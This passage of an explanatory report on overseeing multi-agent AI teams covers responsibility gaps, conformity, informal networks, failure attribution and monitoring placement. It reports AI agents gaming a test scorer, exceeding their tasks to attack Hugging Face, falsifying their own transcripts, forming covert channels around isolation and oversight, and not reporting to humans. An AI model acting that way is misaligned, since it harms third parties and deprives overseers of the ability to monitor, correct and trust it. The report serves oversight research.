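With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same.

Shen and colleagues found little or no gap between teams and single agents for two of OpenAI's models, but this is not very reassuring. GPT-4.1 gave unethical advice even when it worked alone, which left less room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams barely functioned. When the researchers graded the proposals against OpenAI's published specification, they found a gap in only some scenarios.

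### A manager, eight coders and a sepsis program

To investigate the cause of the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues used the nine-agent team described earlier, in which a manager divides the work among eight coders. They ran the two software tasks on five Claude models.

The team's goals in the sepsis task were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14, so a program that stays within budget misses at least half of the cases. The instructions describe missed cases as fatal. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program catches.

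Teams scored lower than single agents by about 59 points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gaps for the two less capable models were only 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, so more capable models don't always have larger gaps. An operator who tested a model's teams on one of these tasks would have learned little about how they would do on the other.

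To study the agents' behavior, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and record whether each agent had:

- run the complete program on real patient data
- seen the program harm patients, for example by missing most sepsis cases
- tried to fix the harm it saw, said that another agent should fix it, or argued that it did not need fixing

Each "yes" needed a supporting quotation from the transcript. An agent could also notice the harm and do nothing about it.

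With Mythos Preview, teams ran the complete program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, and these three behaviors together accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether any had noticed harm, and to 3.9 after adding whether any had tried to fix it.

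This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation but does not prove it. The researchers did not control which teams tested their program, and a team that gave more weight to safety might both test more and design a more cautious program. In the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

The agents' reluctance to go beyond their own modules also has benefits. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it disagrees with them could be dangerous. The problem arose because the manager divided the program without making anyone responsible for the safety of the whole.

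### Why a safety lead worked better than review

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close the gap. Reviewing every module before accepting it did not reliably help, whether the reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager. Asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

The researchers do not explain why review failed. In Shen and colleagues' transcripts, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own, which may help explain the failure. An author may also be less careful when there is a reviewer, much as Sah and Stiglitz expected screeners to be more lenient when a colleague would check the same proposal.

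Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, perhaps because the coders still shared that responsibility. Requiring coders to take safety concerns to the manager did not close it either. That rule helps only if a coder has noticed a problem, and the manager could read files and run programs but not edit the code.

Two other changes worked better. In one, a coder became the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and authorized to edit any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and gave the specification to all the coders. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's score on the sepsis task.

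| Model | Gap to close | Group chat | Safety specification | Safety lead | Lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |

The combination closed the gap for four of the models and about four fifths of it for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview gained 84 points. Since no score can exceed 100, its basic teams caught at most 16 percent of sepsis cases on average, or fewer than five of the 28.

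The lead helped mostly by increasing testing and fixing, which the specification hardly changed. Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification made coders more cautious when they designed their own modules. The group chat let agents raise problems but did not make anyone responsible for looking for them, and it helped substantially with only two of the models.

The ethics lead was less useful in the news task. It raised the safety score by an average of 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, while the specification added 5.3 points and the combination added 8.5, out of a gap of 12.4. On the consulting jobs with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised a team's score above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further. So the combination has better support than either part alone, although Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

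### Groups stuck on an opinion

Conformity can also lead a group to a result that its members would not choose alone. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) calls this conformity a "bystander effect," though it differs from leaving a problem to others. Shehata and Li gave agents a wrong answer and told them that their (simulated) colleagues agreed on it. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of programming problems fell from 100 to 23 percent, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed.

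De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how long a group can stay in such a state. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group, showed it everyone else's opinions and asked it to choose between two positions. The probability of choosing the first position closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

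Here, *m* is the share of agents holding the first position minus the share holding the second, *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own preference for the first position. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent chooses the first position 69 percent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4 percent of the time when everyone else holds the second. A large group that starts out united behind the second position will tend to stay there for a long time, even though every member leans toward the first. At this level of conformity, the group reliably ends up favoring the first position only if *h* is above about 0.27.

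Groups of agents running on Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way on more than 60 percent of the roughly 100 pairs of positions. But groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels, for example, always returned to renewable energy.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "misaligned", but they mean only that it is the opposite of what the group would choose from an even start. Many of their questions were matters of opinion, so a state that is misaligned in this sense need not cause harm. The finding still matters for an overseer who removes a misaligned agent from a team. In one test, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 and brought it to their position. The group kept that position after the 35 left, although none of the remaining agents preferred it.

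### Harm between roles

An overseer who inspects agents one at a time may miss the harm in the sepsis and news tasks. Suppose a program treats a patient only if three modules all detect sepsis, and each module meets its coder's target of detecting 95 percent of cases. If the modules' errors are independent, the program detects only 86 percent of cases. The error lies in how the program combines the modules, which is not part of any coder's assignment.

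This also shows a weakness of oversight coverage as a measure. An overseer could read every agent's messages and check every module against its assignment, yet never run the finished program. The problem can stay hidden without anyone lying, as with structural secrecy at NASA. Running the sepsis program on patient records with known diagnoses and counting the missed cases would easily reveal its failures.

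An overseer can also use the agents' roles to decide where to look, by listing the requirements for the whole product and checking which agent is responsible for each. Any requirement assigned to no agent, or to every agent, is worth testing directly.

Conversely, *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that a well-structured team can be reliable even if its members are not, for example if the operator enforces separation of duties by controlling which information each agent can see. This is consistent with the results on shape, because a team's shape does not determine its members' responsibilities or access to information.

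### The safety lead's own leverage

A safety lead can change any file, and its colleagues may stop looking for problems because they expect the lead to find them. A misaligned lead can do more harm than an ordinary coder and has a ready explanation for editing other agents' work. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a misaligned lead, since all their agents were cooperative. All the agents in a team also ran on the same model, so a lead might share its colleagues' blind spots.

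*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows a formal tension between clear responsibility and shared control. The paper calls an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point, the agent could have guaranteed a different one regardless of what the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. For example, when two agents must both approve a proposal, either could have stopped a bad one, so both are responsible if it goes through.

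Naumov and Tao prove that when agents decide in turn and know all the earlier decisions, the only way to rule out diffusion of responsibility is to let a single agent make the final choice alone, though the others may have a say in which agent that is. The theorem does not cover simultaneous votes. It concerns who is to blame, while the experiments measured whether agents act, so it does not predict that a safety lead will improve a team's work. But it means that an operator who requires a second approval must accept some diffusion in this formal sense.

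The operator can make the lead responsible for finding and fixing problems but have someone else run the final test. For example, someone outside the team could run the sepsis program on patient records that none of the agents had seen. The lead could still edit every file, but the operator would not have to rely on the lead alone to learn whether the program was safe.

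## What happens when agents form an organization nobody designed?

In the official structures described so far, a designer decided which agents could communicate and who directed whom. An organization also has an informal network, the pattern of who actually communicates with and directs whom, and it can differ greatly from the official structure. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed an informal network even though the official design had no links between them.

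### Leaders nobody appointed

In the early 1970s, many groups in the American women's liberation movement tried to work without leaders or formal structure. Jo Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) argued that people who work together always develop some informal structure, so a group can choose only whether to have a formal one as well.

In groups without an official structure, circles of friends who talked outside meetings tended to make the decisions. These elites were rarely conspiracies, and their members did not always realize how much power they had. But the group could not take that power away because it had never granted it. Jo Freeman wanted groups to assign specific tasks to specific people, hold them accountable, rotate the tasks and share information widely. The friends would still have influence, but other members would have a way to challenge it.

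Jo Freeman also wrote that a leaderless group could get things done when it had a narrow task, similar members, constant communication and little specialization. These conditions usually limited such groups to about five people. Agents that run on one model and share a message board can meet the same conditions in much larger numbers, so they may be better than people at organizing informally. Freeman's essay is based on observations of one movement, and *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), an early reply, accused it of distortion.

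Companies with an official hierarchy also have informal networks. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, asked employees whom they trusted, whom they talked to and whom they went to for advice. Managers could often describe the relationships of the five or six people closest to them, but were usually wrong about everyone else. The chief executive of one computer company thought the head of its most important division was central to the network of trust, but that manager was on its margins. Other employees were the hubs of star-shaped networks that nobody had designed. They had far more power than the organization chart suggested, because many colleagues depended on them and not on each other.

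A map of an informal network can also mislead. At one bank, the map showed that a loan officer had no ties of trust to colleagues, and a manager concluded that the officer was expendable. But the map came from a survey of employees, so it could not show the officer's close relationship with the bank's largest client. These examples come from the consulting work of Krackhardt and Hanson, who do not report how often managers make such mistakes.

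### Agents that were supposed to work alone

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in its own isolated environment. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later investigated what happened and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

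Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Some stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages to all of them. On the evening of July 8, one agent used this service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

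Most of this effort went into deceiving the program that scored the test. The agents had soon found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, but the agents' shared belief went uncorrected, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the check.

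The agents' search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company between July 10 and July 13. They broke into parts of its production systems and copied private code and data.

### Coordinators, recruiters and vetoes

A hierarchy began to form within a day. About ten hours after the first request for help, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found the board. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer decided to delegate work. It went on to coordinate hundreds of agents, although nobody had appointed it. Jo Freeman noticed that women with full-time jobs rarely had time to join a movement's elite. Budget may have limited who could lead here in a similar way, since an agent that will soon stop running cannot lead for long.

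While it was active, this coordinator sent an estimated 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. An overseer who counted only the coordinator's own messages would have missed much of this influence.

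At the coordinator's request, some long-running agents became recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' chances on their own tasks. One agent agreed, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently went ahead, although neither the coordinator nor the recruiter had official authority over it.

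The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate checked how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

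Other attempts at coordination failed. One agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off.

A veto could also restrain the group. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real person to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. But the agent that issued the veto had itself found the exposed login details that made the attack possible. The same agents continued with that attack, which was more harmful than the email they had ruled out.

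### No agent at the top

This group had several leaders. The coordinator of the cheating effort sent some assignments related to the attack, but other agents led it, including one that made an important breakthrough and then began assigning colleagues to different parts of the work. In July, before these details were public, a critic quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) asked, "Did the top-level agent know about the hacking", which assumes a hierarchy with one agent in charge.

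Many agents joined without being told to. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labor, while 97 wanted to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, but the difference is large. Removing the coordinator might therefore have slowed the group without preventing the attack.

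Early on July 12, the attack's main coordinators all stopped running, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. The drop doesn't establish that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped at the same moment and the attack had produced little that was useful for deceiving the scorer.

None of the agents told a human about the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. The group had about 1,200 potential witnesses, but about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so nearly all of them probably shared a reluctance to report.

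### What OpenAI could see

In OpenAI's design, the agents had no links to each other, and the package service only supplied packages. But a service that many agents can read from and write to connects each of them to all the others. For 1,200 agents, that makes 719,400 possible pairs. The service was the hub of a large star network, although it was not itself an agent and did not direct any. Wijk and colleagues note that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

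OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to notice this link. The table draws mainly on the timeline in OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Posted requests for help in the shared service during training | No response reported |
| Late May | Used shared information to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
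| June 27 | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | Responders found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the shared service | Staff found it compromised, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Started a new message board | No response reported |
| July 10–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | No response reported |
| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the agents, and then to their role in the attack |

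OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended and almost ten weeks after the first message. By then, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on July 19 came from activity in OpenAI's systems that had played no part in the attack, and without it OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

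Some employees had known about the message board since May or June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. Responders dealt with a network alert and a compromised service, but the people who could have acted on the most important fact, that the agents were organizing, did not learn of it.

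The agents often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were cheating or exceeding their task, so reading it would have revealed a great deal. OpenAI already monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but mainly when employees used the models for coding. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company made this estimate after learning what to look for.

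OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment and stopped all training and use of the research model. It plans to monitor the chain of thought wherever its models can use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the staff on call cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. New rules will also make unauthorized coordination between agents a reason to escalate, and specify who can stop an experiment. These rules address what went wrong on June 27, when responders saw the board and let the run continue.

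Closing one channel may not be enough. The rebuild of the service in early July erased the old message board, but agents had a new one within a day of the restart.

### Finding links that the diagram leaves out

Shared files, caches and memory link agents to each other, even if the system's designers think of them only as storage. An overseer can find many of these links by listing every place that one agent can write to and another can read. If the agents are supposed to be isolated, every entry on the list contradicts the design, and an agent reading another's note proves that the link is in use. In an ordinary team, agents share files for good reasons, so the overseer also needs to know what they use the files for.

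An overseer could not have identified the coordinator in advance from the official structure, because it had the same position as thousands of other agents, with no links or subordinates. Only the messages showed that it was assigning work and that others were following its instructions. The formulas for a hub's influence still apply to such an agent, but the overseer has to calculate that influence from actual traffic rather than the design.

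Records of traffic between agents can be incomplete or wrong. A few agents exchanged information through outside services, which such records can miss. Agents on the board also chose their own names, and at least one accidentally impersonated another, so an overseer needs the system itself to record each agent's identity.

Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These may be different records. Either way, an overseer cannot assume that a transcript is accurate if the agent could have changed it.

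Jo Freeman's remedy was to give informal groups an official structure, but this may not work as well with agents. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalized from this training to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Training agents to work together within an official structure may therefore also make them better at organizing outside it.

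### How much one incident can show

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and focused on July 7 to 13. Their agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they note, such as details of how the main model was trained, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

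The investigators' account of the organization also depends on summaries written by AI agents, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed trees of subagents. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The estimates of the coordinator's influence are therefore less certain than the basic facts of the attack, which OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately.

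OpenAI's own report is also incomplete, as it does not include the exact instructions the agents received (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The attack arose in unusual conditions, which OpenAI calls "an outlier scenario". The agents had impossible tasks, large budgets and reduced safeguards, and most ran on a model trained to be persistent and to collaborate. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software of its commercial products. But those tests measured break-ins, and OpenAI does not say in its report whether the agents also stopped communicating. OpenAI's later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind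 that the company has found in its models, which suggests that it has found milder cases.

Even in these conditions, most agents never joined the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that did were at most 6 percent of those launched. Nearly every agent on the board at the height of the attack took part in it, so the case provides little evidence of how well a single misaligned agent could lead aligned agents who disapproved.

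Informal communication seems to arise under less unusual conditions than the attack did. In the first known request on the earlier message board, which was unrelated to hacking, an agent in a training run in May asked whether another agent had a protein database file it was missing. Ordinary workplaces already have similar unlisted links, such as the shared calendars and documents that Reid and colleagues found.

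## Can a fault be traced to the agent that caused it?

An overseer who notices harm still has to work out which agent caused it. If the overseer blames the wrong agent, the operator may replace a sound one and leave the responsible one in place. A misaligned agent can therefore stay hidden even after the harm is noticed. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong.

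### What counts as the cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. If a run contains several, the paper attributes the failure to the earliest.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. It assigns the fault to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it, because the team could still have recovered until then. Suppose a research agent invents a figure and a verifier approves it. The fault is the verifier's under this rule, whereas it is the researcher's under the first. The second rule may suit a developer who wants to know what to repair, but it is less useful to an overseer looking for misalignment, because the verifier may only have been careless, while the researcher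 may have invented the figure on purpose.

People find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours labeling 184 failures, about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a team's failure often has several valid explanations, and that tests accepting only one of them make language models look worse at this task than they are.

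Some failures come from how agents work together. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, MAST, describes 14 types of failure, based on more than 1,600 records of agent teams. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST shows that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. If a manager agent makes no agent responsible for the safety of a whole program, replacing one coding agent won't fix the cause.

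### How often current methods find the culprit

Zhang and colleagues published 184 failures from 127 agent systems as a benchmark called Who&When. They gave language models the record of each run and asked which agent had caused the failure, and at which step. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

Newer methods do much better on the same failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its method works out which steps used instructions or results from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It identifies the right agent 72.3 percent of the time and the right step 52.7 percent. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports 69.6 percent for agents and 46.2 percent for steps, using Claude Sonnet 5.5.

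Naming the right agent is easier than it sounds, because there are few to choose from. In one part of Who&When, the average run involves 5.7 agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of these runs but the right step in only 6.9 percent, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied failures of Magentic-One, a team of five agents led by a coordinator. Choosing a step at random and blaming the agent that took it identified the right agent 46 percent of the time, presumably because a few agents take most of the steps. GPT-5.5 identified the right agent at most 52 percent of the time.

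Scores also depend heavily on which failures a study uses. The next table adds two collections of longer or more varied records and one in which researchers planted the errors. Two of its rows come from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested one method on both natural and planted errors.

| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (natural) | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
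| Who&When (natural) | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant (natural) | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |
| LongRCA (156 steps on average) | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro (planted) | Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |

Luo and colleagues gave their models the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, which explains part of the drop in accuracy, though probably a small part. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answers in their own tests, accuracy fell by about 7 points for identifying the agent at fault and about 4 for identifying the step.

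The high score on planted errors overstates how well faults can be traced. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty one in 95 to 100 percent of runs. In one of the systems, the method of planting errors also stopped the agent's written reasoning immediately after the error, which marked the faulty step. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

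*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a method that uses a language model's internal activity to locate errors. The method identified the right step in 91 percent of the runs with planted errors, but in only 33 and 45 percent of the runs in the two parts of Who&When, where the failures arose naturally. A misaligned agent's faults may not carry the marks that planting leaves, so the scores on natural failures are a better, though imperfect, guide to how well the method would trace them.

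### What full records add

Who&When mostly contains what agents wrote and leaves out what they read. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much this omission matters. They placed software between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response. They collected 220 failures from three systems. One of the systems is a single agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components.

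A language model given only the agents' outputs named the right agent in 54 percent of failures and the right step in 17 percent. With the full record, it reached 66 and 30 percent. The gain for steps was 13 percentage points, a relative improvement that the paper describes as 76 percent. Most of that gain came from the instructions and context that each agent had received. Without these, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent ignored a piece of evidence or never saw it.

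An operator can also correct a suspected step and rerun the team from there to see whether that fixes the result. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30 to 33 percent. It might help less with a misaligned agent that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

The timing of the error made a much larger difference in Magentic-One. The model found the exact step for 52 percent of errors in the last third of a run, 19 percent in the middle third and 8 percent in the first third. Chen and colleagues link the early failures to the coordinator's planning and assignments, whose effects may not be visible until another agent's work fails much later. Tracing therefore seems weakest for the decisions that give a coordinator most of its influence.

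### An auditor that repeats what the agents believe

If several companies' agents work on one product, it's possible that nobody has a full record of the work, and an auditor may see only the reports the agents filed. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested how well an auditor can trace a fault from such reports.

Six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop. In half of the runs, Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that did not match earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent could see only the information available at its own step. It then filed a report on whether it had found a problem and, if so, what kind, where it suspected the problem had started, and what it had observed.

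A separate language model acted as the auditor and named the step where the defect had entered, using either the reports or the raw documentation of the same run. In a third condition, Arslan deleted only the clause naming the suspected step from each report.

| Agents' model | Did any agent name the true origin? | Full reports | Reports without suspected origin | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
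| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

An auditor that identified the correct step 4.1 percent of the time did far worse than random guessing among the five possible steps, which would be right 20 percent of the time. It usually adopted one of the agents' wrong suggestions. The GPT-4.1 mini agents were especially misleading. When a record was missing, they blamed the first step 95 percent of the time, regardless of where it had gone missing.

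Deleting the suspected origin improved the auditor's accuracy when none of the agents had named the true origin and reduced it when one of them had. With either model, the deletion raises average accuracy if the agents miss the true origin in more than about a quarter of cases. The GPT agents missed it in 59 percent of cases, so the auditor did better without their suggestions. The Claude agents missed it in 27 percent, and the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

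More capable auditors had the same weakness. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, deleting wrong suggestions raised accuracy by 9 to 39 points. In a second simulation, of companies that build and test software together, the gains were 48 and 61 points, and deleting correct suggestions did not clearly lower accuracy.

When an agent reported a defect that did not exist, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34 percent of runs with GPT agents and 63 percent of runs with Claude agents. It accused nobody in 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm. All of these agents were honest. They seemed to avoid blaming their own company, but this tendency disappeared once Arslan accounted for their position in the chain. A misaligned agent might make false accusations deliberately, and these results suggest that an auditor relying on agents' reports would often believe them.

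Arslan originally set out to test a form of diffusion of responsibility. Some agents read that they were individually responsible for raising problems, and others that they shared this responsibility. Arslan hypothesized that the shared wording would do more harm as the six steps were split among more companies, but neither model showed this. In a later, exploratory analysis, agents with the individual wording were 4 to 6 points better at distinguishing defective runs from sound ones, regardless of the number of companies. For GPT-4.1 mini, though, most of this advantage came from one especially emphatic version of the wording.

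### Tracing in hierarchies and flat groups

None of these studies planted the same faults in the same team under different structures. *AgentSoV* covers chains, coordinator-led teams and teams with more complicated links, but each comes from a different dataset. The comparison below is therefore an inference from what the records of each structure contain.

In a tree, every assignment has one sender and one recipient, and the recipient reports back. An overseer can compare what the coordinator asked for with what the worker did, which helps distinguish a bad instruction from bad work. Some evidence suggests that these records are useful. Luo and colleagues' method starts from the final result and follows assignments, handoffs and repeated details backward to decide which steps to examine. It found the right step 2 to 5 percentage points less often when it examined every step instead. A worker's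 faults should therefore be relatively easy to trace in a tree, as long as the overseer has the original assignments.

The record of a group discussion doesn't show which message changed an agent's mind. If eight colleagues have posted messages before an agent makes a mistake, the record shows only what the agent could have read. There may also be no single decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have changed the result. Suppose nine agents discuss a question, then vote without seeing each other's votes, and the wrong answer wins by five to four. Correcting any one of the five wrong votes would have changed the result, so all five are decisive, and blaming the earliest would be arbitrary. If the wrong answer wins by six to three, no vote is decisive, because correcting one would not change the result. In both cases, the real cause could be an agent that persuaded the others during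 the discussion.

Flat groups may also contain several faulty agents that influenced one another. *AgentSoV* includes a dataset of such cases. GPT-5.5's first choice was a faulty agent in 84 percent of them, but it named the exact set of faulty agents in only 17 percent. An overseer who removed only one faulty agent would often leave others in the team.

A common channel does at least keep any single agent from deciding what an overseer can learn about the discussion.

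### When the coordinator keeps the records

If an overseer investigates a failure by reading the coordinator's account of it, the coordinator largely controls the evidence about its own conduct, as Leeson did at Barings.

Arslan did not test this arrangement, but it would probably be harder to audit than the chain. Arslan's auditor received every agent's observations, but a wrong suggestion about the fault's origin was still enough to mislead it. A coordinator could also leave out observations that pointed to it as the source, either deliberately or through careless summarizing.

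Software like Chen and colleagues' can copy records for the overseer before any agent summarizes them. It has to store the copies where the agents cannot reach them, because agents in the July 2026 incident altered some of their own transcripts. Arslan also recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields so that an operator can withhold the conclusions from the auditor.

Even an unreliable tracing method can expose an agent that causes repeated failures. Suppose a method correctly identifies the responsible member of a nine-agent team only 30 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other eight. After 20 failures, it will have identified the responsible agent about six times and each of the others about twice. But if its mistakes all point to the same innocent agent, as the GPT-4.1 mini agents' suspicions did, further failures will add to the evidence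 against that agent. An operator can check for this in advance by planting known faults at every position in a test copy of the team, including the coordinator's, and recording which agent the method identifies.

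## Where should a limited number of checks be placed?

An overseer rarely has the time or money to read every message and check every action. The overseer can use graph theory to find the smallest number of agents to watch in order to see all of a team's communication, and probability theory to calculate the chance that a given number of checks will catch misaligned behavior. Both calculations assume that the overseer's information is genuine, which is least certain when the coordinator may be at fault.

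### Seeing every link

A vertex cover is a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link. An overseer who reads these agents' mailboxes sees every message, because no two agents outside the set are linked. A dominating set only requires each agent outside it to be linked to at least one agent in it. An overseer who reads the mailboxes in a dominating set sees some of every agent's communication, but may miss messages between agents outside the set.

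| Shape (nine agents) | Mailboxes needed to see every link | Mailboxes needed to see some of every agent's communication |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 3 |
| Star | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 2 | 2 |
| Fully connected group, private messages | 8 | 1 |

In the tree, the overseer should read the two middle coordinators' mailboxes rather than the top coordinator's. In the fully connected group, each mailbox shows some of every agent's communication but covers only 8 of the 36 links. Four mailboxes cover 26 links and five cover 30, so an overseer who can accept some gaps has much less to read.

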